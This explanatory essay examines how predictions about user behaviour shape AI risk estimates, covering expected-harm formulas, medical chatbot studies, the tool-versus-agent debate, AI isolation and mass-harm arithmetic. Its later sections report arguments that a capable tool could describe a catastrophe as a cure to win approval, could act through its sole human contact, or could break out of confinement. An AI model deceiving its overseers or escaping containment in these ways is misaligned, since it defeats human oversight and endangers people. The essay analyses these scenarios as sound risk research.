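# How people would use a general-purpose AI, and why predictions about users matter for judging its risks

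## Why the danger of an AI system depends on what people do with it

A general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can do many different tasks, so its users, not its maker, choose what to use it for. They might ask it to translate a letter, fix a bug in a program, explain a blood test or write a message that tricks a stranger into giving up a password. In late 2025 at least 700 million people used one of the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the research for governments. How much good or harm results depends partly on the software and partly on what people ask for, how far they believe the answers and how much they let the system do unsupervised. Any claim that such a system is dangerous or safe therefore depends on a prediction about how people will behave, which those making the claim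 often leave unstated.

### Why the maker cannot list the uses

In most software, a programmer writes out what the program will do. Developers of general-purpose AI instead train a model, the core of the system, on very large amounts of text, images or other data, and the patterns it learns also work for tasks that nobody trained it on. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), which compares rival definitions, adds the lack of a fixed purpose. Without one, it is harder for a developer to think through how people might come to harm than it is for the maker of a kettle.

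The maker of a base model also may not know how or why other firms adapt it. These firms train the model further on their own data and build it into their own applications. A small number of models now support products in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues note that this makes it hard for developers and regulators to monitor everything a given model is used for.

Earlier safety engineers faced less of this problem. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by breaking it into smaller failures and giving each one a probability. That works where engineers can specify and bound the ways a machine may fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this can't be done for general-purpose systems in open-ended surroundings. Makers can still draw up categories of use by asking experts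 and studying past incidents, and product-safety law expects them to foresee some misuse. But such a list will always have gaps, because even the harmful uses form an "almost endless universe", as Goldstein and Sastry (2024) write in *The PPOu Framework*, which sets out a method for judging how likely misuse is.

### Capability and use

Most safety tests measure either what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) calls these capabilities and propensities. Both kinds of test usually leave out who is using the system and for what purpose.

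That omission matters because the same output can be harmless or harmful. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing emails, which lure people to a malicious page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary. It mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on governing the most advanced models, had already made a similar point about copywriting, which can help a company write internal notices or a propagandist write disinformation. The difference may not be visible while the model is in development.

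Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them afterwards, so a model should simply refuse to make them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, goes further and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. The reply is more convincing on this point, because what a model can do limits the harm that can come from it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not help to design a weapon at all. But estimating how much harm to expect within that limit requires knowing what people do with the model.

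Misuse is deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write letters from an invented bank. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output or actions more readily than its accuracy warrants, as when a parent gives a child the dose a chatbot suggested without reading the packet. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes overreliance as trust without the necessary caution and oversight. Delegation is letting an AI decide or act on a person's behalf, for example by having it choose and pay for a flight. Agents make this possible because they can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, instead of only giving answers. Delegation can be reasonable, but it becomes overreliance when the agent isn't accurate enough to justify how little the user checks it.

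Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population and into its routines. For example, one clerk in an office tries a chatbot in spring, and by winter the whole office drafts its letters with one.

The remaining two terms compare a world with the AI to a world without it. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI than with the other tools they have. If beginners repair six faults in ten with a chatbot and four in ten with a search engine, the uplift is two faults in ten. Marginal risk is the risk an AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible, so a chatbot that repeats a lock-picking guide from the public library adds next to none. Marginal risk differs from one use to another, and estimates of it go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that openly released models added little risk when used to detect software flaws automatically, but substantial risk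 when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues described a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

### Expected harm as a sum

In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. To turn that into a quantity for a general-purpose system, one adds up over all its uses:

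$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{u} N_u \times p_u \times s_u$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of times per year people use the system for $u$, $p_u$ is the chance that one such use leads to harm, and $s_u$ is the severity of that harm. All three depend on what people do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the same product of frequency, probability and magnitude in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For attacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes per year.

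| Term | What the system contributes | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | Price, speed, range of abilities | How many take it up, what they ask, how often |
| Chance of harm per use | Error rate, refusals | How they put the request, whether they check, how skilled an attacker is |
| Severity | Which tools it can operate | What is at stake, which accounts and records they open to it |

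Marginal risk has a formula too. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the product for each route of attack twice, once with AI and once for a baseline without it, and add up the differences:

$$\Delta = \sum_{j} \left( N_j^{\text{AI}}\, p_j^{\text{AI}}\, s_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0}\, p_j^{0}\, s_j^{0} \right)$$

An AI can raise the risk from cyberattacks by drawing in more attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each success more harmful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. The estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of them, and no single factor accounted for the rise. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

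Tests of a model miss the number of uses more completely than any other factor in its danger. In an invented example, a system refuses 95% of the requests in each of two categories of harmful request. Requests in the first category make up one in a hundred of all requests, and those in the second make up one in a hundred thousand. Out of a million requests, the system then complies with 500 in the first category and, on average, half of one in the second. A test that reports only refusal rates would give both categories the same score. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests in real use. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates.

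Users of AI agents also affect the chance of harm by choosing how many steps an agent takes before a person reviews its work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action as $1-(1-h)^T$, where $h$ is the chance at each step and $T$ is the number of steps before review. If $h$ is one in a thousand, again an invented figure, the chance that something has already gone wrong is 1% after ten steps, 9.5% after a hundred, and 63% after a thousand. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional, but by its formula, doubling the steps less than doubles the risk.

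The sum is limited because it needs a common unit for very different harms and treats a thousand small losses as equal to one loss a thousand times as large, which many people would not accept. It is also poorly suited to slow effects that no single use causes. For instance, Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers labour market disruption.

### A million medical questions

Suppose people ask a chatbot one million medical questions in a year, and it gets one in 1,000 wrong, or 1,000 in total. If users check 90% of the answers with a doctor, they act on 100 of the wrong ones. If they check only 10%, they act on 900, even though the model is the same. The developer would have to cut the error rate to one in 9,000 to keep the careless users from coming to more harm than the careful ones.

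The example assumes that doctors catch every error, that users act on whatever they do not check, and that they check right and wrong answers equally often. Real behaviour does not fit these assumptions neatly. In the poll behind KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used chatbots this way in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a professional, and of those who asked about mental health, 58% did not. In the example, users would act on 420 wrong answers at the first rate and 580 at the second, both somewhere in the middle of the invented range. This estimate is rough, because a person with a trivial question has no reason to see a doctor, and a person who does see one may never mention the chatbot. Many people use both AI and doctors. In a West Health survey, 59% of recent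 users of AI for health said they did research with it before seeing a doctor, and 56% said they did so after.

The example also treats the error rate as a fixed property of the model, but an experiment suggests that the rate can be higher when people use the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do about it. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either one of three chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) or whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group that used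 their normal methods.

The losses came at two points. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. And although the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, users often did not include it in their answer. The percentages are dated, since better models have replaced the ones tested, which were from 2024. But people have long had difficulty turning their own complaint into a usable question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap and points out that doctors have long closed it by taking a history. In a classic study, the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

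Expected benefit depends on users in the same way, and the same formula applies with benefit in place of harm. A correct answer helps only if somebody asks the question, understands the reply and acts on it. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models contained the medical knowledge, but most of the benefit did not reach the participants.

### Three predictions about people

Anyone who uses the formula has to predict three things about users. The first is how fast people will adopt AI and who they will be. The speed of adoption affects the number of ordinary uses, and it matters whether the new users are hospital pharmacists or teenagers alone at night. The second is how much control users will hand over, meaning how often they will check answers and how much they will let agents do before checking the work. The third is how many people will use AI to do harm, and what skills, resources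 and intentions they will have, because Goldstein and Sastry stress that the likelihood of misuse depends on these as well as on the model.

Errors in these predictions multiply. A forecast that overestimates both uptake and unchecked use by a factor of three overstates the harm ninefold, even if its assessment of the model is exactly right. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a forecast may be close to correct even when the predictions behind it are wrong.

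Theory and surveys are two of the five kinds of evidence that bear on the predictions. Theory, such as the formula for agents, derives consequences from assumptions. It can show which quantity matters most, but not the value of that quantity. Surveys can cover people who never use the technology and include questions about motives. But their accuracy depends on respondents' memory and candour, and few people who commit fraud will admit it to a pollster.

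Usage records, which are logs of real conversations or agent actions, don't rely on people's memory. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* drew on 116,890 completed sessions from a public symptom checker in 2025. The logs included the symptoms people entered, the urgency of the advice and the length of each session. They also included what users said they intended to do next, but not what they actually did. Experiments such as Bean and colleagues' can isolate a cause because researchers randomly choose who gets the chatbot, but someone acting out a headache has less reason to take care than someone who has one.

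Case reports show that a harm has happened and how. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and traced most of the harm to where and how the systems were used, rather than to the model alone. For example, a school might introduce a system without age-appropriate settings. Collections of case reports cannot show how often harm occurs, because people don't report the uses that went well. Reports of misuse are also skewed towards people who were caught.

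## Arguments about whether people would let AI act on its own

People argued about how much control users would hand to an AI long before anyone could measure it. One long-running dispute began in 2011 over the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity which warned that a machine far more intelligent than humans could wipe them out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the institute had neglected the ordinary way people use software, which is to ask it for an answer and then decide for themselves what to do.

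### The map program

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and nothing in the program pushes the driver to follow it.

From this he drew a contrast between two kinds of program, which he called tools and agents. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well. An agent carries the action out. In symbols, both compute

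$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A}\; U\big(\text{outcome predicted for } A \text{ from data } D\big)$$

where $U$ is the score, and they differ only in whether the last line of the program reports $A^{*}$ or executes it. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the last line can choose either ending. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all modern software. He therefore held that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.

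His estimate of the danger depended on that default. If somebody switched on an all-powerful agent without experimenting first, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the argument for its safety. He considered tools dangerous too, but "much safer than agents", and gave no figure for them. The overall risk is then

$$r = a \, r_{\text{agent}} + (1-a)\, r_{\text{tool}}$$

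where $a$ is the chance that people run the system as an agent. With 90% for agents and an invented 5% for tools, the risk is about 6% if $a$ is one in a hundred and about 48% if $a$ is one in two. The machine is equally capable in both cases. Most of the reassurance comes from $a$, which is a prediction about people.

A year earlier, Karnofsky had explained why he expected $a$ to be small in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone call and several weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. He wrote that connecting the map to the car's controls is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", and that people let software act only once they are very confident it is safe. Tallinn answered that a developer could turn the tool into an agent with a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and carried it out. He also expected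 "enormous strategic pressure" on rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human.

Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it made little difference. He argued that a greedy owner would ask the system for superweapons but would not want to let it act on its own, since that would endanger the owner too. The first such owner would probably win before several reckless owners could start competing. He therefore worried more about a person using the system to seize power than about the system acting unsupervised.

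Tallinn then tried to quantify the disagreement. He summarised Karnofsky's view as a probability of at least 99% that three conditions would all hold: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability below 10% simply because there were so many conditions, and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky replied that the summary wasn't exactly his position but was close enough. Moderate doubt about each condition is enough to make all three together unlikely. If the conditions are equally likely, each given the ones before it, a total of 99% requires about 99.7% for each, while a total of 10% requires only about 46%.

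The condition about side effects concerns the software, but the other two depend largely on what developers and users choose to do. Karnofsky traced the disagreement partly to "social science-type intuitions" about how people would use such an AI, and he cited the history of ordinary software as evidence for those intuitions.

### Software that does not ask

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, read that history differently. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that a computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car applies stability control without first suggesting it to the driver. Factory robots move by themselves instead of telling workers how to move. Trading programs place orders in microseconds. People overlook this software because they mostly see the small part that waits for their input. He argued that designers leave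 people out whenever human advice takes too much time or money, or adds too little.

That trade-off can be written as a rule. A person who bears all the costs should keep a check only if

$$q \times L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the check prevents a loss, $L$ is the size of the loss and $c$ is the cost of checking. For memory allocation, $L$ is tiny and thousands of interruptions would make the computer unusable. For a machine that could reshape the world, $L$ is enormous, so Yudkowsky's examples do not show that people would drop the check there. Karnofsky's expectation that people wait until they are confident follows from the same rule, because confidence is a belief that $q$ is small.

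But the rule protects other people only if whoever decides also bears the loss. Even a rational firm will stop checking too early if it profits from speed and others bear the losses from accidents. $q$ can also be small for the bad reason that the person checking can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Yudkowsky thought this would happen with any very capable tool. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a planning system offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as described. After a dozen such answers, the user takes them on faith. The chess example is more convincing, because a laboratory could make the protein and test it before treating a patient. People could not test a plan for a whole economy in this way.

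Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that users would have difficulty judging a tool's plans from its summaries. A realistic plan would be a list of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, so the user would have to rely on the tool's description of the outcome. If the tool chose the description that people were most likely to approve of, it might describe a catastrophe as a cure. Armstrong granted that human involvement would stop some plans. For example, people carrying out a list of murders would give up after the first two, whereas an agent could finish it. But a tool that searches for plans likely to succeed would favour plans that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. He concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent. One commenter objected that Karnofsky probably had in mind a weaker and more transparent system, whose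 reasoning people could monitor.

These arguments about checking apply to careful and careless users alike. They raise $r_{\text{tool}}$ in the formula but don't change $a$. If Yudkowsky and Armstrong are right about very capable systems, it makes little difference whether people let such a system act, because approving its plans would be nearly as dangerous. The choice between advice and action still matters a great deal for weaker systems, whose answers people can check.

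### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that tools would lose out to agents because agents are worth more money and learn better. The economic argument is about what users and firms will choose, but the argument about learning would hold even if no customer wanted an agent.

For the economic argument, Gwern relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow come to take up most of the time. If a person's work takes a share $h$ of the original time, and an AI does everything else $k$ times faster, then

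$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. Take an invented job of ten hours, one of which is human review. At first, removing the review saves one hour in ten. Once an AI does the other nine hours' work in six minutes, the job takes an hour and six minutes, and removing the review makes it eleven times faster. The reviewer works as fast as before, but the price of keeping the reviewer has risen steeply.

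If a human accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its speed. Gwern also describes a form of chess in which people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked from the program's suggestions and no longer had to be grandmasters. From about 2007, human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. The US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, which adds to the pressure to let the drones fly themselves.

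Trading and chess move fast and have a clear measure of success, and war has an opponent, but a surgeon planning an operation does not face a rival who acts in microseconds. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". That claim is hard to refute, because the pressure may exist even if people don't adopt agents. The same essay also predicts that people will systematically prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse, which is a stronger claim that could be shown to be false.

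Gwern gives several reasons for that preference, and they need different evidence. One is that individuals want results, not advice. For example, they would like to reach a destination without driving. Another is that economic and military competition puts anyone who keeps a person in the loop at a disadvantage, which could happen even if most individuals disliked agents. Gwern adds that people differ, so some will choose agents whatever the rest do. This is almost certainly true, but it doesn't predict what a typical user will do, and it matters mainly if a few agents can do great harm. Gwern notes that Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), expected narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agents.

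The argument about learning begins with a short proof that, with enough data, an agent should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever action helps, because it can always refrain from acting and just give advice. Acting can help by letting a system choose what to learn from. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where one category gives way to another. With random labelled examples, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$. If it can pick each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of one in a thousand, that means about a thousand random examples or about ten chosen ones. Gwern's most famous example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and superhuman level by playing against itself.

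However, AlphaGo's experiments took place inside a simulated game. A developer can let a system act during training and then sell a version that only gives advice, so even if a system learns better by acting, it doesn't follow that users will let the finished product act.

Language models also weaken the claim about learning. A comment on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* attributes ChatGPT's grasp of instructions to imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce what people have written. Training with rewards came afterwards. So a system can acquire much general ability without first acting in the world. Gwern counts imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning too, but this broader definition protects the claim by leaving little that could contradict it. Gwern also found that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents well after being trained only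 to predict text. This finding matters more for predictions about users, because it suggests that someone can turn a system into an agent even if its developer trained it as a predictor. Tallinn made a similar point about the trivial master program.

Karnofsky later wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had become more worried about AI. He had guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, possibly including the distinction between tools and agents, but getting to know AI researchers helped change his mind. His account is evidence of what experts believed, but it is little evidence of how users would behave.

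### "Nobody would be so foolish"

A simpler objection is that nobody would be foolish enough to let a powerful AI act on its own. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a well-known, narrower version of this argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He was discussing scenarios in which an AI pursues a badly stated goal to a ruinous end, such as turning all matter into paper clips. He called these scenarios self-refuting for two reasons. They require humans to be gifted enough to design an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, but also foolish enough to hand it "control of the universe" before they have tested it. They also require the AI to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet make elementary mistakes about what people meant.

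Pinker's claim applies only to people who would give an AI "control of the universe" without testing it. Someone who lets an agent answer email after a month's trial has given it far less control and has tested it first. Pinker could therefore keep his claim while accepting that people will hand over a good deal of control, step by step and after tests. So the claim is no reason to dismiss the risk of a gradual handover in which every step looks sensible. It also concerns a single decision, whereas thousands of firms and millions of users each decide separately how much access to grant.

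Pinker's positive argument relies more on institutions than on individual good sense. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. Pinker sees no reason to think that the same societies will suddenly give untested machines total control of the physical world. This record is a good reason to expect caution about frequent, survivable failures, but a weaker reason to expect it about the kind Tallinn feared, which happens once and can't be reversed.

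The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) replied to Pinker in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, and that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. Russell took Pinker to be saying that it is inappropriate to draw attention to the risks at all, but Pinker's chapter doesn't go that far. Russell is right about how safety improves, though, and if warnings helped reduce accidents, the reduction is a poor reason to dismiss new warnings.

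### Keeping the AI isolated

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address the foolishness objection in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that anyone could make an AI harmless by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", since it could not cure cancer either. Developers build AI to change the world, so they will give it ways to do so. An AI that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more money than one that can't.

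They add that isolation would fail even if developers tried it. Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and its owners hope to get miraculous technology through her. Alice will have to carry out steps she does not understand, so the AI will be acting in the world through her. This would happen even if the AI never tricked her, because its owners are asking for inventions beyond human understanding.

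A completely isolated AI is useless, but a developer can choose something between total isolation and open internet access. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a system that receives a set of axioms and a statement, returns a proof or disproof, and resets to its initial state after every problem. Such a system would know almost nothing about the outside world, and a separate program could check its proofs. Another commenter thought that pure mathematics would not change the world, and that adding knowledge of physics, and eventually of people, would make the system both more useful and more dangerous. Usefulness and danger may both rise, but they need not rise at the same rate. People can get much of the benefit and keep most of the safety where they can easily check the answers.

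The argument about competition is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company constrained its AI tightly, a more reckless developer would build a different AI that would take control of the future. In 2012, people made a similar argument to Karnofsky, that developers would build agents in a race for power. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of short-sighted greed, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe AI. He accepted that some people might launch unsafe agents, and proposed security measures to stop them.

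Karnofsky's later view is closer to his critics'. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that some AI developers do not believe in the risks and that others may be willing to accept them. He said that if everyone who worried about the risks left the field, the rest would eagerly take over their work and progress would slow only slightly. He also denied that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which every party would prefer restraint but each fears that the others will cheat. A reliable agreement between firms could remove the pressure in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would do much less if some firms never wanted restraint. In either case, a firm can release an agent that it considers unsafe without being foolish in Pinker's sense.

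Some people who accept that isolation would eventually fail still object that safety advocates never seriously campaigned for it. They say Yudkowsky persuaded technologists that isolation would not work, so the technologists decided not to try it. They argue that after a strong campaign, OpenAI might have connected its models to the internet a year or two later, or not at all. One proposal was to train a model on data containing nothing about humans or computers and keep it in a sealed simulation. Its owners could inspect and sell the games and artwork it made, while researchers studied it safely. Worried colleagues replied that this would help only for a short time, because a much more intelligent system would break out. Some of them later considered it a reasonable compromise.

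Nobody can know whether such a campaign would have succeeded. AI companies would probably have resisted a limit that made their products less capable, and it may be difficult to make enjoyable games without knowing anything about people. Still, the objection weakens the inference that developers would have connected their systems even under pressure. They did so when few people were pressing them not to, so their choice is better evidence of how they act without that pressure.

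### What would count against each argument

The arguments differ in how much they assume about individuals and how much about competition, and different observations would undermine them.

| Argument | Premise about individuals | Premise about competition | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: tools are the default | People let software act only when confident that it is safe | Rivalry rarely overrides this caution | Many users give broad powers to agents that they know make serious errors |
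| Yudkowsky: most software acts without asking | People drop checks that cost more than they save | None needed, though rivalry raises the cost of delay | People keep costly checks that almost never catch anything |
| Gwern: agents win economically | People prefer results to advice | Firms that keep a person in the loop lose business | Advice-only products hold their market against equally good agents at the same price |
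| Gwern: agents learn better | None | None | Systems that never choose their data or actions match the best that do |
| Pinker: nobody gives total control to an untested machine | Engineers test before they hand over control | Safety rules withstand commercial pressure | Firms put untested agents in charge of dangerous equipment |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: developers will not isolate AI | Customers pay for AI that can reach their data and the web | A cautious firm's AI loses out to a reckless developer's AI | A leading developer isolates its best system for years and keeps its lead |

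Some of these observations are easy to misread. A user who stops approving each of an agent's actions after fifty harmless requests may be careless or may have learned that approval adds little, and the log looks the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to see whether users take back control after errors and check more when more is at stake. Heavy delegation of small tasks, such as sorting email, would support Yudkowsky's point about everyday software but would be weak evidence of whether anyone would let an AI run a power station.

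Personal preference and competition are also hard to separate in companies, because staff may both like agents and fear rivals. Hobbyists are more informative, because someone who runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a home computer has no competitors. If hobbyists hand over as much control as firms do, competition cannot be the whole explanation.

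## Arguments about how many users would try to cause mass harm

Deliberate mass harm depends on very few people, whereas the dispute over delegation is mainly about what most users and firms would do. If one user could kill a million people with an AI's help, everyone else's good behaviour would not offset those deaths. If one user in a billion did so each year, the expected deaths would equal those from a fault that killed one user in a thousand. A company would almost certainly notice the fault, but a survey or sample of conversations is unlikely to include the one user in a billion. People have therefore relied mostly on argument to estimate how many users would try to cause mass harm.

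### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the minority who would "act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves" the "apocalyptic residual". A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could have made a bomb from common materials. He finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

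His reason is that human character and circumstances vary so much that any act, however immoral or self-defeating, will attract some fraction of people. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and wanting to see what would happen. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Punishment would not deter them, even if the police were certain to catch them all.

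The variety of human motives is a good reason to expect some such fraction, but it doesn't show how large that fraction is. Among eight billion people, a small fraction could be one in a million, which is 8,000 people, or one in a hundred billion, which is most likely nobody. Bostrom's figure is a judgement, not based on any survey or count.

The danger also depends on how many attackers it would take. Destroying civilisation one city at a time would need hundreds of them, whereas a weapon that spread by itself might need only one. Since nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. A simple case gives a number in that range. Suppose the attackers needed could number anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving a residual of 10,000 people then cuts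 the risk by

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 10{,}000} \approx 7.5\%$$

In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that societies use deradicalisation to reduce the number of people who would try to cause mass harm. On Bostrom's assumptions this would achieve little, because the few who remained could still be enough to cause it. It would achieve much more if most attempts were likely to fail.

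### The arithmetic of a small minority

Take an AI system with one billion users and suppose that one in ten million of them would use it to attempt mass harm. That makes 100 people. Suppose also that each has a 1% chance of success, whatever happens to the others. All these inputs are invented. The chance that at least one person succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The risk is about 10% with ten willing people and about 39% with 50. Halving the group from 100 to 50 therefore removes more than a third of the risk, compared with 7.5% in Bostrom's case.

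If $n$ willing people each independently have a small chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about $1 - e^{-np}$, which depends only on the product $np$. A hundred attackers are therefore about as dangerous as ten who are each ten times as likely to succeed.

| Willing people | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
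| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A company can count its users, but nobody has measured the share willing to attempt mass harm or their chance of success. Raising or lowering both tenfold from the middle of the table changes the risk from roughly even to nearly certain or remote. A longer period raises the risk in the same way as more people do. If ten willing people try each year, with the same 1% chance, the chance of at least one success within ten years is again 63%.

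The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar arithmetic to biology. He let $E$ stand for the number of people or groups able to end civilisation and $P$ for the chance per year that each of them does so. The median time until somebody does is then

$$\frac{\ln 2}{E \times P} \approx \frac{0.7}{E \times P}$$

To estimate $E$, he counted the people who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found almost 180,000. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until civilisation ended would be 3.8 years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same equation, but also considers that an attack might require money and staff as well as knowledge. If only 2,755 organisations were capable of an attack, and each had the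 same chance, the median would rise to 251 years.

Neither result is a forecast. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms than publish on genetic techniques, and no data support choosing one in a million over one in a billion. His model also assumes that the technology never fails once someone uses it. But the comparison shows how much the result can change with the definition of "able", even if people's intentions stay the same.

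### When attempts depend on one another

The 63% figure assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Real attempts would share some factors, most importantly the AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system can help with an attack. If it can, each of the 100 people has a 10% chance of success, so about ten succeed. If it can't, they all fail. Each person's chance is still 1% on average, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success drops from 63% to about 10%, because every attempt fails if the system can't help.

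Shared uncertainty therefore makes it less likely that any attack succeeds, but raises the number of successes to expect if any do. People should focus on the chance of at least one success if a single one would end everything, and on the expected number of successes, which shared uncertainty doesn't change, if each attack adds its own harm.

Sotos writes that allowing $P$ to vary around its average would only shorten the expected survival time. That is correct if $P$ differs between people. For example, if one person in the hundred is certain to succeed and the other 99 are harmless, the average chance is still 1%, but disaster is certain. Sotos's claim is wrong if everyone has the same unknown chance, as in the example of the AI that may or may not help. A risk assessor who knows only the average could reasonably put the chance of disaster at 10%, 63% or 100%.

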